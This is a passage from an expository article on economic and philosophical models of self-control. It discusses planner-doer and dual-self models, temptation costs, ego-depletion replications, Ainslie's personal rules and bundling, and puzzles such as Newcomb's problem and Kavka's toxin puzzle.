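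Rules avoid the guilt but are less flexible. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who interviews loan applicants himself because he makes better decisions that way. When he hires someone equally skilled, he may switch to a credit-scoring formula, because an employee who doesn't keep the profits may be careless or favour friends. Similarly, a dieter may refuse invitations to lavish dinners but rely on guilt at ordinary meals. Shefrin and Thaler count Ainslie's personal rules among the planner's techniques, but Ainslie thinks they make a separate planner unnecessary.

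### Saving and mental accounts

The model predicts that people will accept poor financial terms in return for restraint. Shefrin and Thaler point to Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest, and to people who borrowed against their own savings accounts at a higher rate than the accounts paid. They also reinterpret a 1970s Denver survey in which people's answers about when they would like to receive a bonus implied average discount rates of 36% to 122% a year, depending on the group and the question. Anyone that impatient should be eager to borrow at 20%, yet 81% said they would not borrow $1,000 in cash at the rates they expected to pay, which were generally below 20%. Shefrin and Thaler suggest that these people had a rule against borrowing, which didn't apply to an unexpected bonus.

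Another prediction is that compulsory pensions increase total saving, because people don't reduce their other saving by the full amount. Early evidence fitted this but was weak, since people who like saving may choose employers with pension plans. In 2014, a much larger study of Danish records by Raj Chetty and colleagues found that automatic pension contributions raised total saving substantially, whereas tax subsidies mostly led people to move money they had already saved. This supports the prediction, but people who pay little attention to their pensions would behave the same way.

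The original model treated all money alike. Shefrin (2020), in *Unfinished business*, says it lacked temptation and mental accounting, which he and Thaler added in 1988. A mental account is a category in which a person places some of her money, such as current income, savings or future income. In the 1988 version, the more money there is in the account she is spending from, the harder it is to hold back. Current income is the easiest to spend. Breaking into savings or borrowing against future income carries a psychological "entry fee", so people tend either to leave those accounts alone or to take a large amount.

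*Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) gives an example of someone who earns a total of 50 over youth, middle age and retirement, with no interest and no discounting. If restraint took no effort, she would spend 16.7 in each period, whenever the income arrived. Under Shefrin's assumptions about how hard restraint is, and with a retirement income of 9.2, her spending in youth equals her income in youth if that income is between 1.1 and 9. If she earns slightly less than 1.1, she incurs the entry fee and her spending jumps to 9.6.

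Few people are at such a tipping point. The more general prediction is that people spend more of an increase in income than of an equal increase in wealth. Shefrin adds that an entry fee can outlast its purpose. Some retired people who refused for decades to touch their capital find it too painful to start spending it, and live more poorly than they need to.

### What resisting costs

The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe temptation without dividing the person at all. They start from her preferences between menus, before she has to choose a meal. Suppose she thinks a salad is worth 10 and a burger 4. At lunchtime, the salad has a temptation value of 0 and the burger 5. If u is what a meal is worth and v is its temptation value, then the value of a menu is:

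U(menu) = max(u + v) − max(v)

The diner chooses the meal with the highest u + v, which is 10 for the salad and 9 for the burger, so she picks the salad. The burger is the most tempting item, with a v of 5, so the menu is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her. She loses the other 5 by having to resist the burger. A menu with only salad would be worth 10, so she would give up as much as 5 to have the burger removed, even though she isn't going to eat it. If the burger's v were above 6, she would eat it and the menu would be worth 4, with nothing lost to restraint.

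In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a person's preferences never change. In the morning she already knows how tempting a burger will be and what she will do about it. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that removing the burger from her options therefore makes her unambiguously better off. Strotz couldn't conclude this, because in his model a later self might object. But Gul and Pesendorfer measure her welfare by the ranking she would use if she could commit herself in advance, which assumes that this ranking deserves priority.

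*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) again divides the person into two parts. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves who share its tastes but ignore the future. In each period, the long-run self can change the short-run self's preferences before it acts, but only by giving up some present enjoyment. The loss depends on how much more the short-run self would have enjoyed the best forgone option than the one taken. Because the long-run self can predict the short-run self's response, the game reduces to a single optimization problem. This problem has one solution in standard economic applications, whereas the game with no planner can have many equilibria.

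In this model, it takes almost no effort to control decisions that affect only later options, because the short-run self doesn't care about them. If one short-run self withdraws money from the bank and another spends it, the person can save as much as if she had no self-control problem. Cash in hand tempts her, so she spends all of a small cash windfall but less of the same sum paid into her account. Fudenberg and Levine thus explain a pattern that Shefrin and Thaler attributed to mental accounts.

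Fudenberg and Levine also argue that the cost of restraint should rise more than proportionally with the pleasure given up. Suppose the cost is one fifth of the square of the difference in temptation value. Resisting the burger still costs 25/5 = 5, so nothing changes on the original menu. Now the restaurant adds a cake worth 0 to the diner but with a temptation value of 7. The table gives each meal's worth minus the cost of resisting the most tempting item.

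| Meal | Worth | Temptation value | Without the cake | With the cake, proportional cost | With the cake, squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Burger | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Cake | 0 | 7 | | 0 | 0 |

With the squared cost, she switches from salad to the burger when cake is available, even though she doesn't eat it. She compromises because resisting the cake completely has become too hard. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula rules out this switch, because an item she doesn't choose can't affect how she ranks the others.

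Other assumptions about the effort of self-control lead to different behaviour. Benhabib and Bisin's *Self-Control and Consumption-Saving Decisions* (2002) models a person who resists temptation only when the harm from giving in would outweigh the effort of keeping her attention on a goal. She therefore gives in to small temptations and resists large ones, while Fudenberg and Levine's diner may do the reverse.

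### One valuation system or two?

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), a background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize, describes the planner–doer model as an early example of the two-system models now common in psychology and neuroscience. In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen seemed to find the two systems in the brain when they scanned people choosing between gift certificates available on different dates. Parts of the limbic system and nearby regions, which respond to reward, were more active when one certificate was available that day. Areas of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delays, and were relatively more active when people chose the later reward. McClure and colleagues linked the first group of regions to β and the second to δ. Fudenberg and Levine cited the study in support of their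 model.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this interpretation in 2007. Their participants chose between $20 immediately and larger sums at delays of up to six months. Kable and Glimcher estimated each person's discount curve from these choices and used it to calculate how much each delayed sum was worth to that person. Activity in several of the supposedly impulsive regions, including the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, rose and fell with that value. If these regions responded only to immediate rewards, their activity should not have followed the value of money that was months away. A simpler explanation of the earlier result is that immediate rewards produce more activity because they are worth more to the person.

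Later work mostly supports a common valuation system. A 2013 meta-analysis of 206 imaging studies by Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Kable found that activity in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlated with subjective value across many kinds of reward. But other regions can affect how people use these values. In a 2009 study by Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel, dieters rated fifty foods for taste and health and then chose between them. Activity in the ventromedial region reflected the food's value in all the dieters, but a dorsolateral region was more active in those who turned down tasty, unhealthy food. In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt people's left lateral prefrontal cortex. This made them choose immediate money more often but didn't change how they rated the rewards.

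These results fit a model in which control has its own mechanism, but they don't show that there is a doer who values only the present. Shefrin still locates the doer's impulse in the limbic system, and Kable and Glimcher's result counts against that. The dorsolateral activity doesn't have to belong to a planner with its own preferences either, since a person following a personal rule would also have to keep the rule in mind and apply it to the food in front of her.

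### Does self-control run out?

In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that hungry students who had to eat radishes and leave chocolates alone later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students allowed to eat the chocolates lasted about 19. Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, and psychologists called its exhaustion ego depletion. Fudenberg and Levine's model in *Timing and Self-Control* (2012) includes a similar "cognitive resource," which makes control harder or easier depending on how much of it the person has recently used. Shefrin cites another 1998 depletion paper for his assumption that each further bit of restraint is harder than the last.

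Large replications have since found little or no depletion. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined results from 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. Baumeister objected that their first task didn't require enough self-control. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with him on the theory, then led a project with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants, using procedures chosen with advice from depletion experts. The effect, reported in 2021, was 0.06, again not reliably different from zero. A smaller project with 12 laboratories, led by Junhua Dang, did report an effect that year, but of only about 0.10.

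The failures remove most of the reason to think that an hour of restraint makes the next hour much harder. They cast less doubt on the idea that restraint is costly while it lasts. Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 model explicitly excludes any effect of past self-control on its present cost, and Gul and Pesendorfer's doesn't need one. Fudenberg and Levine supported their assumption that the cost of self-control rises with experiments on mental load. In one, people remembering a seven-digit number chose cake over fruit salad more often than people remembering two digits. This effect differs from depletion because the memory task and the choice compete at the same time.

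### What moves the planner?

Ainslie objects that models with a planner don't explain what motivates the planner, or what stops it from using its strength to serve temptation. A drinker who hides bottles around the house, for example, is using foresight and effort to keep drinking. If the planner discounts the future as steeply as the momentary selves do, it should want a drink when one is close. If it doesn't, the modellers have assumed the patience they set out to explain.

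Economists who model a planner usually defend it as a convenient description. Shefrin and Thaler say people behave "as if" they had two sets of preferences, and Fudenberg and Levine say the two selves in their model could equally be two subsystems of one self. This is a reasonable defence of a model used to predict how much people save, because an economist can learn a lot from the fact that restraint takes effort without knowing how people restrain themselves.

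However, Shefrin argues that the planner–doer model is more than convenient, and that it captures how people actually make decisions better than a game between successive selves does. That is a claim about mechanism, so Ainslie's question needs an answer. Shefrin and Thaler partly answer it by observing that a rule can be adopted only if the current doer is willing, which is why some Christmas clubs gave new members a free gift. If every rule has to offer something to the self in control at the time, the planner has no power of its own and has to work with the rewards available at that moment, as Ainslie's interests do.

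### Where the predictions differ

Ordinary preference reversals can't settle the dispute. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, state that in finite settings their model can reproduce the behaviour that time-inconsistent models generate.

The salad menu offers a better test. A sophisticated agent with no planner and no cost of restraint wouldn't pay to remove a burger she was sure to refuse, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's diner would pay up to 5. Séverine Toussaert tested this in 2018 by giving people a tedious task with a tempting story available to read. Between a quarter and a third wanted the story to be unavailable, but would rather have the choice than be made to read it. When Toussaert gave some of these people the choice anyway, nearly all resisted, as they had expected to. This is good evidence that resisting has a cost, although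 it comes from one short laboratory task.

Toussaert's observation of what people did, as well as which menu they preferred, was important because Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, show that any preferences between menus that fit a cost of temptation also fit a Strotz agent who is unsure how strong her temptation will be. If the diner expected to eat the salad one time in six and the burger otherwise, the menu would be worth 10 × 1/6 + 4 × 5/6 = 5 to her, as before. She would pay the same to remove the burger, but she would usually eat it if it stayed. Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, favours a theory with a similar element of chance, in which people sometimes act without considering the consequences.

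Toussaert's result doesn't refute Ainslie, because a person who keeps a rule may also find it unpleasant to be near what it forbids. Ainslie's account differs more clearly from Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 model on the effects of past choices. In the model, whether a dieter ate cake yesterday makes no difference today if her options and their appeal are unchanged. In Ainslie's account it can make a large difference, because yesterday's choice changes what she expects of herself. If self-control is depleted by use, refusing one dessert should make the next harder to refuse, but if it depends on her confidence in her future conduct, as Ainslie holds, the next should be easier.

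## How do personal rules work as treaties between selves?

A personal rule, such as never drinking on weekdays, is a resolution to treat every choice of a certain kind alike, which a person keeps without outside enforcement. Aristotle thought people resist temptation better when they decide by a general principle than when they consider only the case in front of them, and Victorian psychologists described willpower in much the same way. Few of them explained why a principle would help someone resist a drink within reach. Ainslie's explanation is that hyperbolic discounters are more patient when they value many choices together, and that the fear of setting a bad precedent stops them from going back to valuing each choice alone.

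### Adding up a series of choices

Suppose the agent with k = 1 per day must choose between 60 immediately and 100 a day later, and that the same choice comes back every three days. Considered alone, today's choice favours the smaller-sooner (SS) reward over the larger-later (LL) one by 60 to 50. Bundling means valuing a whole series of similar choices together instead of one at a time. If she bundles four choices, she discounts each reward for its own delay and adds up the results:

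- SS every time: 60/1 + 60/4 + 60/7 + 60/10 = 89.6
- LL every time: 100/2 + 100/5 + 100/8 + 100/11 = 91.6

She now prefers to wait on all four occasions, including today. The SS reward is ahead by 10 in today's choice, but the LL reward is ahead by 5, 3.9 and 3.1 in the later ones, because none of those rewards is close yet. Two or three choices would not have been enough to outweigh today's SS reward. The calculation assumes that the values of separate rewards add up. Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, cites experiments with short series that support this assumption.

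Bundling doesn't change an exponential discounter's preference. In every pair, the LL reward is worth 100δ/60 times as much as the SS reward, so the ratio of the two totals stays the same however many pairs she adds. With δ = 0.5, she prefers the SS reward by 60 to 50 for one choice and by 68.6 to 57.1 for four. Bundling can change a beta–delta discounter's preference, however. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, she prefers to wait once she bundles three choices, by 101.7 to 97.8. Evidence that bundling makes people more patient therefore counts against exponential discounting but doesn't show which of the other two curves is right.

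### One exception now, patience later

Bundling alone can't explain self-control, because the agent makes only today's choice today, not all four. The best outcome for today's self is to take the 60 and have her later selves wait. The table shows what each outcome is worth to her today.

| | Later selves wait | Later selves yield |
|---|---|---|
| She waits today | 91.6 | 79.6 |
| She yields today | 101.6 | 89.6 |

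Whatever her later selves do, she gets 10 more by yielding. But if they all reason this way when their turns come, she gets 89.6 instead of the 91.6 she would get if they all waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard story, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both get longer sentences than if both stay silent.

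Two suspects who expect to meet again may stay silent for fear of revenge. Ainslie acknowledges that a later self can't take revenge on an earlier one, but he argues that a lapse has much the same effect. A dieter who breaks her diet today expects less from it. Tomorrow's self then has less to lose by breaking it too, and if she does, today's self loses the slimmer future she was counting on. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction. A person uses her present choice as evidence of her future choices, and this affects the present choice.

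How strong must the evidence be? For simplicity, suppose the later selves will either all wait or all yield. Let p be the chance that they wait if she waits today, and q the chance that they wait if she yields. Their waiting is worth 12.0 to her, so she should wait today only if:

12.0 × (p − q) > 10

Yielding must therefore reduce the chance of later compliance by at least 0.83, which is a lot to expect from one lapse. With ten choices in the series, later compliance is worth 22.9 and the necessary drop is only 0.44. With a hundred choices, the drop is about 0.19. This may be why people resolve to give something up for good rather than for a fortnight. A long enough series can make the necessary drop arbitrarily small for a hyperbolic discounter, but it never falls below 0.37 for the beta–delta discounter above, because the value of very distant choices shrinks too quickly.

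The drinker who abstained for fear of drinking forever relied on her later selves to follow a fixed strategy. Here, the agent only has to believe that what she does today is a good guide to what she will do later. The philosopher Michael Bratman has objected that such evidence gives her no reason to wait. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have formally modelled a similar idea.

Ainslie demonstrated these incentives to a conference audience with an imaginary game show. He would go along the rows, asking each person to cooperate or defect, and stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people had played. A defector would win one euro, while a cooperator would win ten cents for each person in the room, including herself. Cooperating therefore costs a player 90 cents, and she comes out ahead only if her choice persuades more than nine later players to cooperate instead of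 defecting. Nobody has a reason to punish a player who has already had her turn. But each player looks at the earlier moves to guess what the rest will do, so one defection makes others more likely.

A person can also use confidence in her later selves as an excuse to give in now. Brown (2008), in *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory*, models an agent for whom giving in makes a temptation stronger the next time, and resisting makes it weaker. When the number of choices is finite, she may resist because the choice will come up again. But she may also give in today because she expects to resist later, like the agent who yields today and gets 101.6 because her later selves wait. Brown's agent can overcome this procrastination by adopting different beliefs about what her choice will lead to, although this method loses its power when the choices continue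 indefinitely.

Ainslie thinks the most convincing evidence for self-prediction is a thought experiment he published with the psychologist John Monterosso in 1999. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight. She has no reason to refuse the cigarette she is craving. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, she has no reason to refuse it either. Ainslie concludes that tonight's cigarette matters as a precedent, not for any physical effect on her later choices.

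This conclusion goes too far. The angel protects her future smoking from every influence, so the promise would also cancel the effect of a cigarette that strengthened tomorrow's craving chemically. The thought experiment shows that tonight's cigarette matters mainly because of the cigarettes that may follow, but it leaves open whether her expectations of herself connect tonight's cigarette to later ones.

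### Bright lines, exceptions and lapses

A rule can protect a series of choices only if the person can tell which choices it covers. Ainslie borrows the lawyers' term "bright line" for a boundary that leaves no room for argument. Abstaining from alcohol is a bright line, because no amount between nothing and a first drink could serve as a rival limit. A limit of two drinks is less secure, since the reasons for allowing two nearly always support a third. Dieters are worse off than drinkers because they can't give up food, so they have to draw a line somewhere in the middle.

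If the agent can persuade herself that today doesn't count, she can take the 60 without expecting any less of her later selves, and she gets the 101.6. Thanksgiving is a fairly safe exception for a dieter, because it comes once a year, she can't bring it forward, and her conduct that day is poor evidence of what she will do on an ordinary day. A hard day at work is a worse excuse, because nearly every later self could use it, and if they all do she ends up with 89.6. The smoker who ate token sandwiches so that he could have his evening tobacco was arguing with himself about what counted as a meal. Much of the struggle with temptation is this kind of argument about whether a case is exceptional.

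The same arithmetic explains why one lapse leads to others. Yielding can't reduce the agent's confidence by more than the confidence she has. With four choices, she can't keep the rule unless she is at least 83% sure that her later selves will wait if she does. Suppose she is 90% sure, and then a lapse reduces this to 70%. Even if a second lapse would destroy all her remaining confidence, the drop would be only 70 percentage points, less than the 83 required, so she yields again. With ten choices, 70% may still be enough if yielding again would reduce it to about 26% or less.

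Psychologists who study relapse in drinkers, smokers and dieters call this collapse the abstinence violation effect. The Victorian psychologist Alexander Bain had already observed that one defeat undoes many victories. In 2002, Monterosso, Ainslie and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry by having people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers and giving them false reports of their partners' moves. Reported defections lowered players' cooperation more, and for longer, than later reports of cooperation raised it. But the players believed they were responding to other people, and people may forgive themselves more easily than they forgive strangers.

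A person can use this fragility by staking a great deal on a single vow. *Unbreakable Resolutions as an Effective Tactic for Self-Control*, a 2021 article, recommends the method based on two historical cases, Mahatma Gandhi and a nineteenth-century Prussian prince, and explains its success partly by delay discounting. In the example of the 60 and the 100, regarding a vow as unbreakable would bring q close to zero, since a person who breaks it once has no reason to trust it again. But two men who kept their vows can't show how often the method works. People who broke such vows would have lost the tactic, and they are less likely to have written about it.

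### Testing bundling in the laboratory

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello published the main experiment on bundling with people in 2001. Students faced five weekly choices between a smaller sum of money immediately and a larger one a week later. Some chose each week, while others had to make one choice at the start for all five weeks. Ainslie reports that those who chose once picked the larger sum substantially more often, and that the effect was even greater when the rewards were amounts of pizza.

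Having to choose once for all five weeks is a commitment device. It removes the prisoner's dilemma because a student can't make an exception for today, so the result shows only that people value a series as the hyperbolic formula predicts. A third group provides a better test of personal rules. These students also chose week by week, but the experimenters suggested at the first choice that it might indicate what they would choose later. Their self-control fell between that of the other two groups, although they were as free to change their minds as the other students who chose weekly.

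André Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues later used the same three conditions. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 review, reports that their participants also discounted less after the suggestion, and less still when they had to choose for the whole series. Three of the four bundling experiments in the review increased patience. Ainslie admits that suggesting or imposing a series has had modest effects, which he attributes to short series and small rewards.

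A student who hears that her first choice predicts the rest could infer that the experimenter hopes she will choose well, which may also explain why the suggestion worked. Ainslie himself warns that people in experiments tend to do what they think the experimenter wants and to give the answer they consider rational.

Another problem is that a choice covering five weeks involves five times as much money as a choice covering one, and people discount large sums less than small ones, as Kirby's auctions showed. A student might therefore become more patient because the total is larger, even if she doesn't care how many payments it comes in. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, designed a study of 252 people to separate the effect of the total from the effect of the number of payments, using bundles of one, three and nine payments. They also compared the participants' choices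 with the sums the hyperbolic formula predicts.

Evidence from rats makes both alternative explanations less likely. In 2003, Ainslie and Monterosso found that rats chose larger, later rewards more often when one choice settled three trials at once than when they chose separately on each trial. Rats don't try to impress experimenters, and researchers have generally not found that they discount large rewards less than small ones. The experiment is good evidence that bundling itself increases patience. It can't show that rats make rules, since one choice bound them for all three trials.

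Some psychologists predict that seeing a choice as one of a series will weaken self-control. Someone choosing between a tasty breakfast and a healthy one may be more likely to take the tasty one if she thinks about future breakfasts, because she can plan to eat well tomorrow. This doesn't have to conflict with Kirby and Guastello's result, because their students heard that today's choice would probably predict the later ones. A person who thinks only about having more chances can make an exception today and hope to be patient later. So seeing choices as a series should help people's self-control only if they believe that their choices will resemble one another.

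Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann examined whether people see their present conduct as a guide to their future conduct. They had two hundred adults do long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. Two days before each occasion, the participants stated how much work they intended to do and how much they expected to do. Before the first task, they also predicted how much they would revise these figures for the second. They showed little awareness that their conduct the first time would be a guide to the next. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their intentions as resolutions. That may be right, but his theory requires people to draw conclusions about their future conduct from their present conduct often, and this experiment is one of very few that have tried to observe them doing so.

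The game show has also been hard to turn into an experiment. When Ainslie and two colleagues ran it for real money with a roomful of recovering addicts, social pressure affected the players more than the rewards did.

### Resolve and suppression

Until 2021, Ainslie used "willpower" to mean keeping personal rules. He then divided it into two mechanisms, resolve and suppression. Someone who uses resolve keeps both options in view and treats the present choice as a test of how she will choose in future. Someone who uses suppression avoids reconsidering, for example by looking away from the cake or thinking about something else. Children who manage to wait for a second marshmallow mostly use suppression. Suppression can work for minutes, but a craving that lasts for days will force a person to reconsider, and she then needs a reason to refuse.

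Ainslie regards habit as a result of willpower, not a third mechanism. He distinguishes routines, such as getting dressed in a certain order, from good habits, such as running every morning. A person can break a routine whenever she likes and resume it the next day. But if she skips a run without an excuse, she finds it harder to go the next morning. She may feel a rush of pleasure when a storm keeps her indoors, which suggests she doesn't simply prefer running. In Ainslie's view, a good habit is a personal rule that temptation has stopped challenging, and it depends less on how often she has run than on how rarely she has skipped without a good reason.

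Ainslie also argues that resolve can become effortless. Reuven Dar and colleagues found that Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath have no urge to smoke that day, although they have strong urges on other days. They found the same in flight attendants during flights. Ainslie explains this by treating craving as a kind of preparation, which dies out where the reward never follows. A person who intends to refuse but isn't sure she will is prone to surges of craving. When the dessert trolley arrives, she feels a little appetite and takes it as a sign that she may give in, which increases her appetite.

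Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the division between resolve and suppression but deny that the Sabbath smokers are using either. In their view, willpower is resistance to a present temptation, and these smokers aren't tempted. They also argue that seeing a choice as an instance of a rule requires abstract thinking, which always takes some mental work. If Ainslie defines effort as the work of operating a method of self-control, resolve must involve effort. Massin and Gauchot suggest calling the effortless cases habits, which would require little change to Ainslie's theory.

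The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides agree that resisting an urge can become unnecessary, but it is also partly factual. If a rule still protects the Sabbath smoker, a plausible excuse should bring the craving back within minutes, whereas it should make little immediate difference if only a routine remains.

Another commentary on Ainslie's article questioned whether resolve is mainly a matter of resisting hyperbolic discounting. People need resolve for more than refusing treats. A doctoral student, for example, may need it to continue with a thesis when she doubts that the thesis is any good. Ainslie can account for the days when she is tired or bored by treating the relief of stopping as an SS reward, but not for her doubts about whether the LL reward exists. Adding up future rewards won't help if she has lost confidence in what they are worth. Other commentators complained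 that he hadn't described self-prediction precisely enough for it to be tested.

Brain scans might provide such a test. Resisting an urge usually goes with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, as it did in the dieters who turned down tasty food. In 2013, Molly Crockett and colleagues found that this activity was lower when people had bound themselves in advance to wait for a better reward than when they waited with the tempting option still open. Ainslie predicts that a personal rule will also reduce this activity. He suggests scanning people whose rules apply only on certain days, such as those who avoid meat on Fridays, and comparing their responses to the same temptation on days when the rule applies and days when it doesn't.

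### What rules cost

Ainslie thinks people can have too much willpower. He expects those who rely heavily on personal rules to become legalistic, because a rule needs a clear test and most worthwhile aims don't have one. A dieter who wants to be healthy can argue endlessly about whether a meal is healthy, so she counts calories instead. She then sticks to her calorie limit even when she is ill and needs more food. She may also stop enjoying meals, because each one matters to her mainly as a test of her diet.

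A rule also gives her a reason to deceive herself. If she breaks it without noticing, she gets the immediate reward and keeps her confidence, which is the 101.6 outcome again. Ainslie thinks this incentive can produce gaps in people's awareness of their own behaviour. For example, a drinker might avoid counting her drinks so that she doesn't find out she has passed her limit.

People may also give up on part of their lives to protect the rest. Ainslie imagines a student who means to speak in class and loses her nerve. If she sees this as one small failure, she can try again next week. But she may see it as a sign that she can't overcome shyness anywhere, and then each further attempt puts her courage in other situations at risk. She can limit the damage by deciding that she is someone who can't talk in class. This protects her confidence elsewhere but leaves her none to stake on speaking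 in class, so she has no way to begin again. Ainslie explains some long-standing bad habits and symptoms the same way.

Ainslie links extreme reliance on rules to obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, in which people are rigid, perfectionist and preoccupied with control. (This differs from obsessive-compulsive disorder, which involves intrusive thoughts and rituals.) He suggests that narrower sets of rules may produce anorexia or miserliness. His evidence is that these conditions resemble what his theory predicts for excessive rule-keeping. To test the claim, researchers would have to find out whether people become more compulsive after they start relying on strict rules, since it is just as plausible that rigid people are drawn to such rules.

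A person with a strong will may still not be rational, as the miser shows. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso write that rationality for a hyperbolic discounter could mean either never changing her preferences just because a reward is near, or getting what she would choose from the greatest distance in time. A miser who can't spend a coin without feeling that he has started on the road to ruin is consistent, but from far enough ahead he would prefer a life in which he sometimes spent his money. He might do better to lock most of it in a savings account, because he could then spend the rest without setting a precedent.

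## Is it rational to honour an intention once its benefit is in hand?

A personal rule requires someone to refuse what she wants now because of what her later selves will do. In the 1990s, the philosopher Michael Bratman questioned this with the example of a pianist who plays at a club every night and has dinner before each performance with a friend who offers him good wine. Wine spoils his playing, and at any other time of day he cares more about playing well than about drinking. But at dinner he would rather have the wine, and whenever he drinks it, he regrets it later.

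Ainslie would advise the pianist to treat tonight's wine as a precedent. Bratman objected that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate because each can reward or punish the other, whereas Tuesday's pianist can't reward or punish Monday's, who is already in the past. He concluded that abstaining on Monday may be a sign that the pianist will abstain on Tuesday, but that wanting a good sign is no reason to abstain.

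Ainslie and Monterosso accept that later selves can't retaliate, but reply that the prospect of further lapses deters the pianist just as retaliation would. This reply works only if drinking on Monday makes him more likely to drink on Tuesday.

### Does a lapse cause later lapses or only predict them?

Suppose half of all people are firm and half are lax, and the agent choosing between the 60 and the 100 doesn't know which she is. A firm person has a 98% chance of waiting today and, whatever she does today, a 98% chance of waiting on all the later occasions. For a lax person, both chances are 2%. If the agent waits today, she can be 98% sure she is firm, and so about 96% sure she will wait on all the later occasions. If she yields, she can be only about 4% sure she will.

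The difference of 0.92 is more than the 0.83 she needed to make waiting worthwhile in a series of four choices. But in this example, yielding does not harm her later conduct. Whatever she does today, she will probably wait later if she is firm and probably won't if she is lax. Either way, she gets 10 more by taking the 60 today.

Philosophers disagree about such cases because of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, describes a version in which one box contains $1,000 and another contains either a million dollars or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the uncertain one. Last night, someone who predicts such choices with 99.9% accuracy put the million in the uncertain box if he expected you to take only that box. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what to expect given that you do it, so they value taking one box at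 $999,000 on average and taking both at $2,000. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it brings about. Since the choice cannot change what is in the boxes, they take both and get $1,000 more than they would have from one. They would also tell the agent to take the 60 if her choice only revealed whether she was firm.

But much of recursive self-prediction still holds on a purely causal view. Tomorrow's self is also unsure whether she is firm, and she remembers what she did today. If a lapse today makes her less confident that waiting will protect anything, she is more likely to yield, and today's choice has helped cause tomorrow's. Ainslie's claim that people benefit from not noticing their lapses depends on a process like this. If a lapse were only a symptom of a weak will, overlooking it would not help anyone keep a rule.

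A causal reasoner should count only the effect of the lapse itself. Suppose that yielding lowers the chance of later compliance by 0.3, and that the rest of the 0.92 reflects the kind of person she already was. She should then yield in the series of four choices but wait in a series of a hundred, where a drop of about 0.19 is enough to justify waiting. She would have no reason to keep her rule if she were certain to forget the lapse and it had no other lasting effect. An evidential reasoner might still keep it, because her choice would be just as good a sign of her future conduct.

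It is hard to tell how much of the effect is causal, because people who lapse differ from people who don't. An experiment can avoid this problem by imposing the lapse. In 1975, Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave some students milkshakes, then asked them to taste ice cream. Dieters assigned a milkshake ate more ice cream than dieters who weren't. The milkshake therefore made them eat more, rather than just revealing who was weak-willed. But because they drank it at the experimenters' request, they could infer little from it about their own willpower. They may simply have thought that the day's diet was already ruined.

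Holton also asks whether the information people get from their own choices is accurate. In 1984, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found that people kept their hands in cold water longer if they believed this indicated a healthy heart. Holding on for that reason is poor evidence of a healthy heart, because the person's heart no longer explains her endurance. Holton suggests that resisting temptation may be different. A smoker who refuses a cigarette because she wants to see herself as someone who can refuse has still refused it. But she also needs to know whether she will refuse next week. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that a choice someone regards as a test case is a better guide to her later choices than one she makes on a whim, so regarding a choice as a precedent helps to make it one.

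### The toxin puzzle

The pianist will be glad later if he keeps his resolution, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes someone who would gain nothing by keeping hers. A billionaire offers her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she will then be free to change her mind.

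She would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She knows this tonight. If she plans to change her mind in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink. The billionaire's contract also forbids her to hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for not drinking.

Kavka answers that she can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He regards intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for the act, and the billionaire has given her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. He compares this to belief, since people can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary person could not form the intention just by deciding to,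 and the most prominent dissenters are Edward McClennen and David Gauthier.

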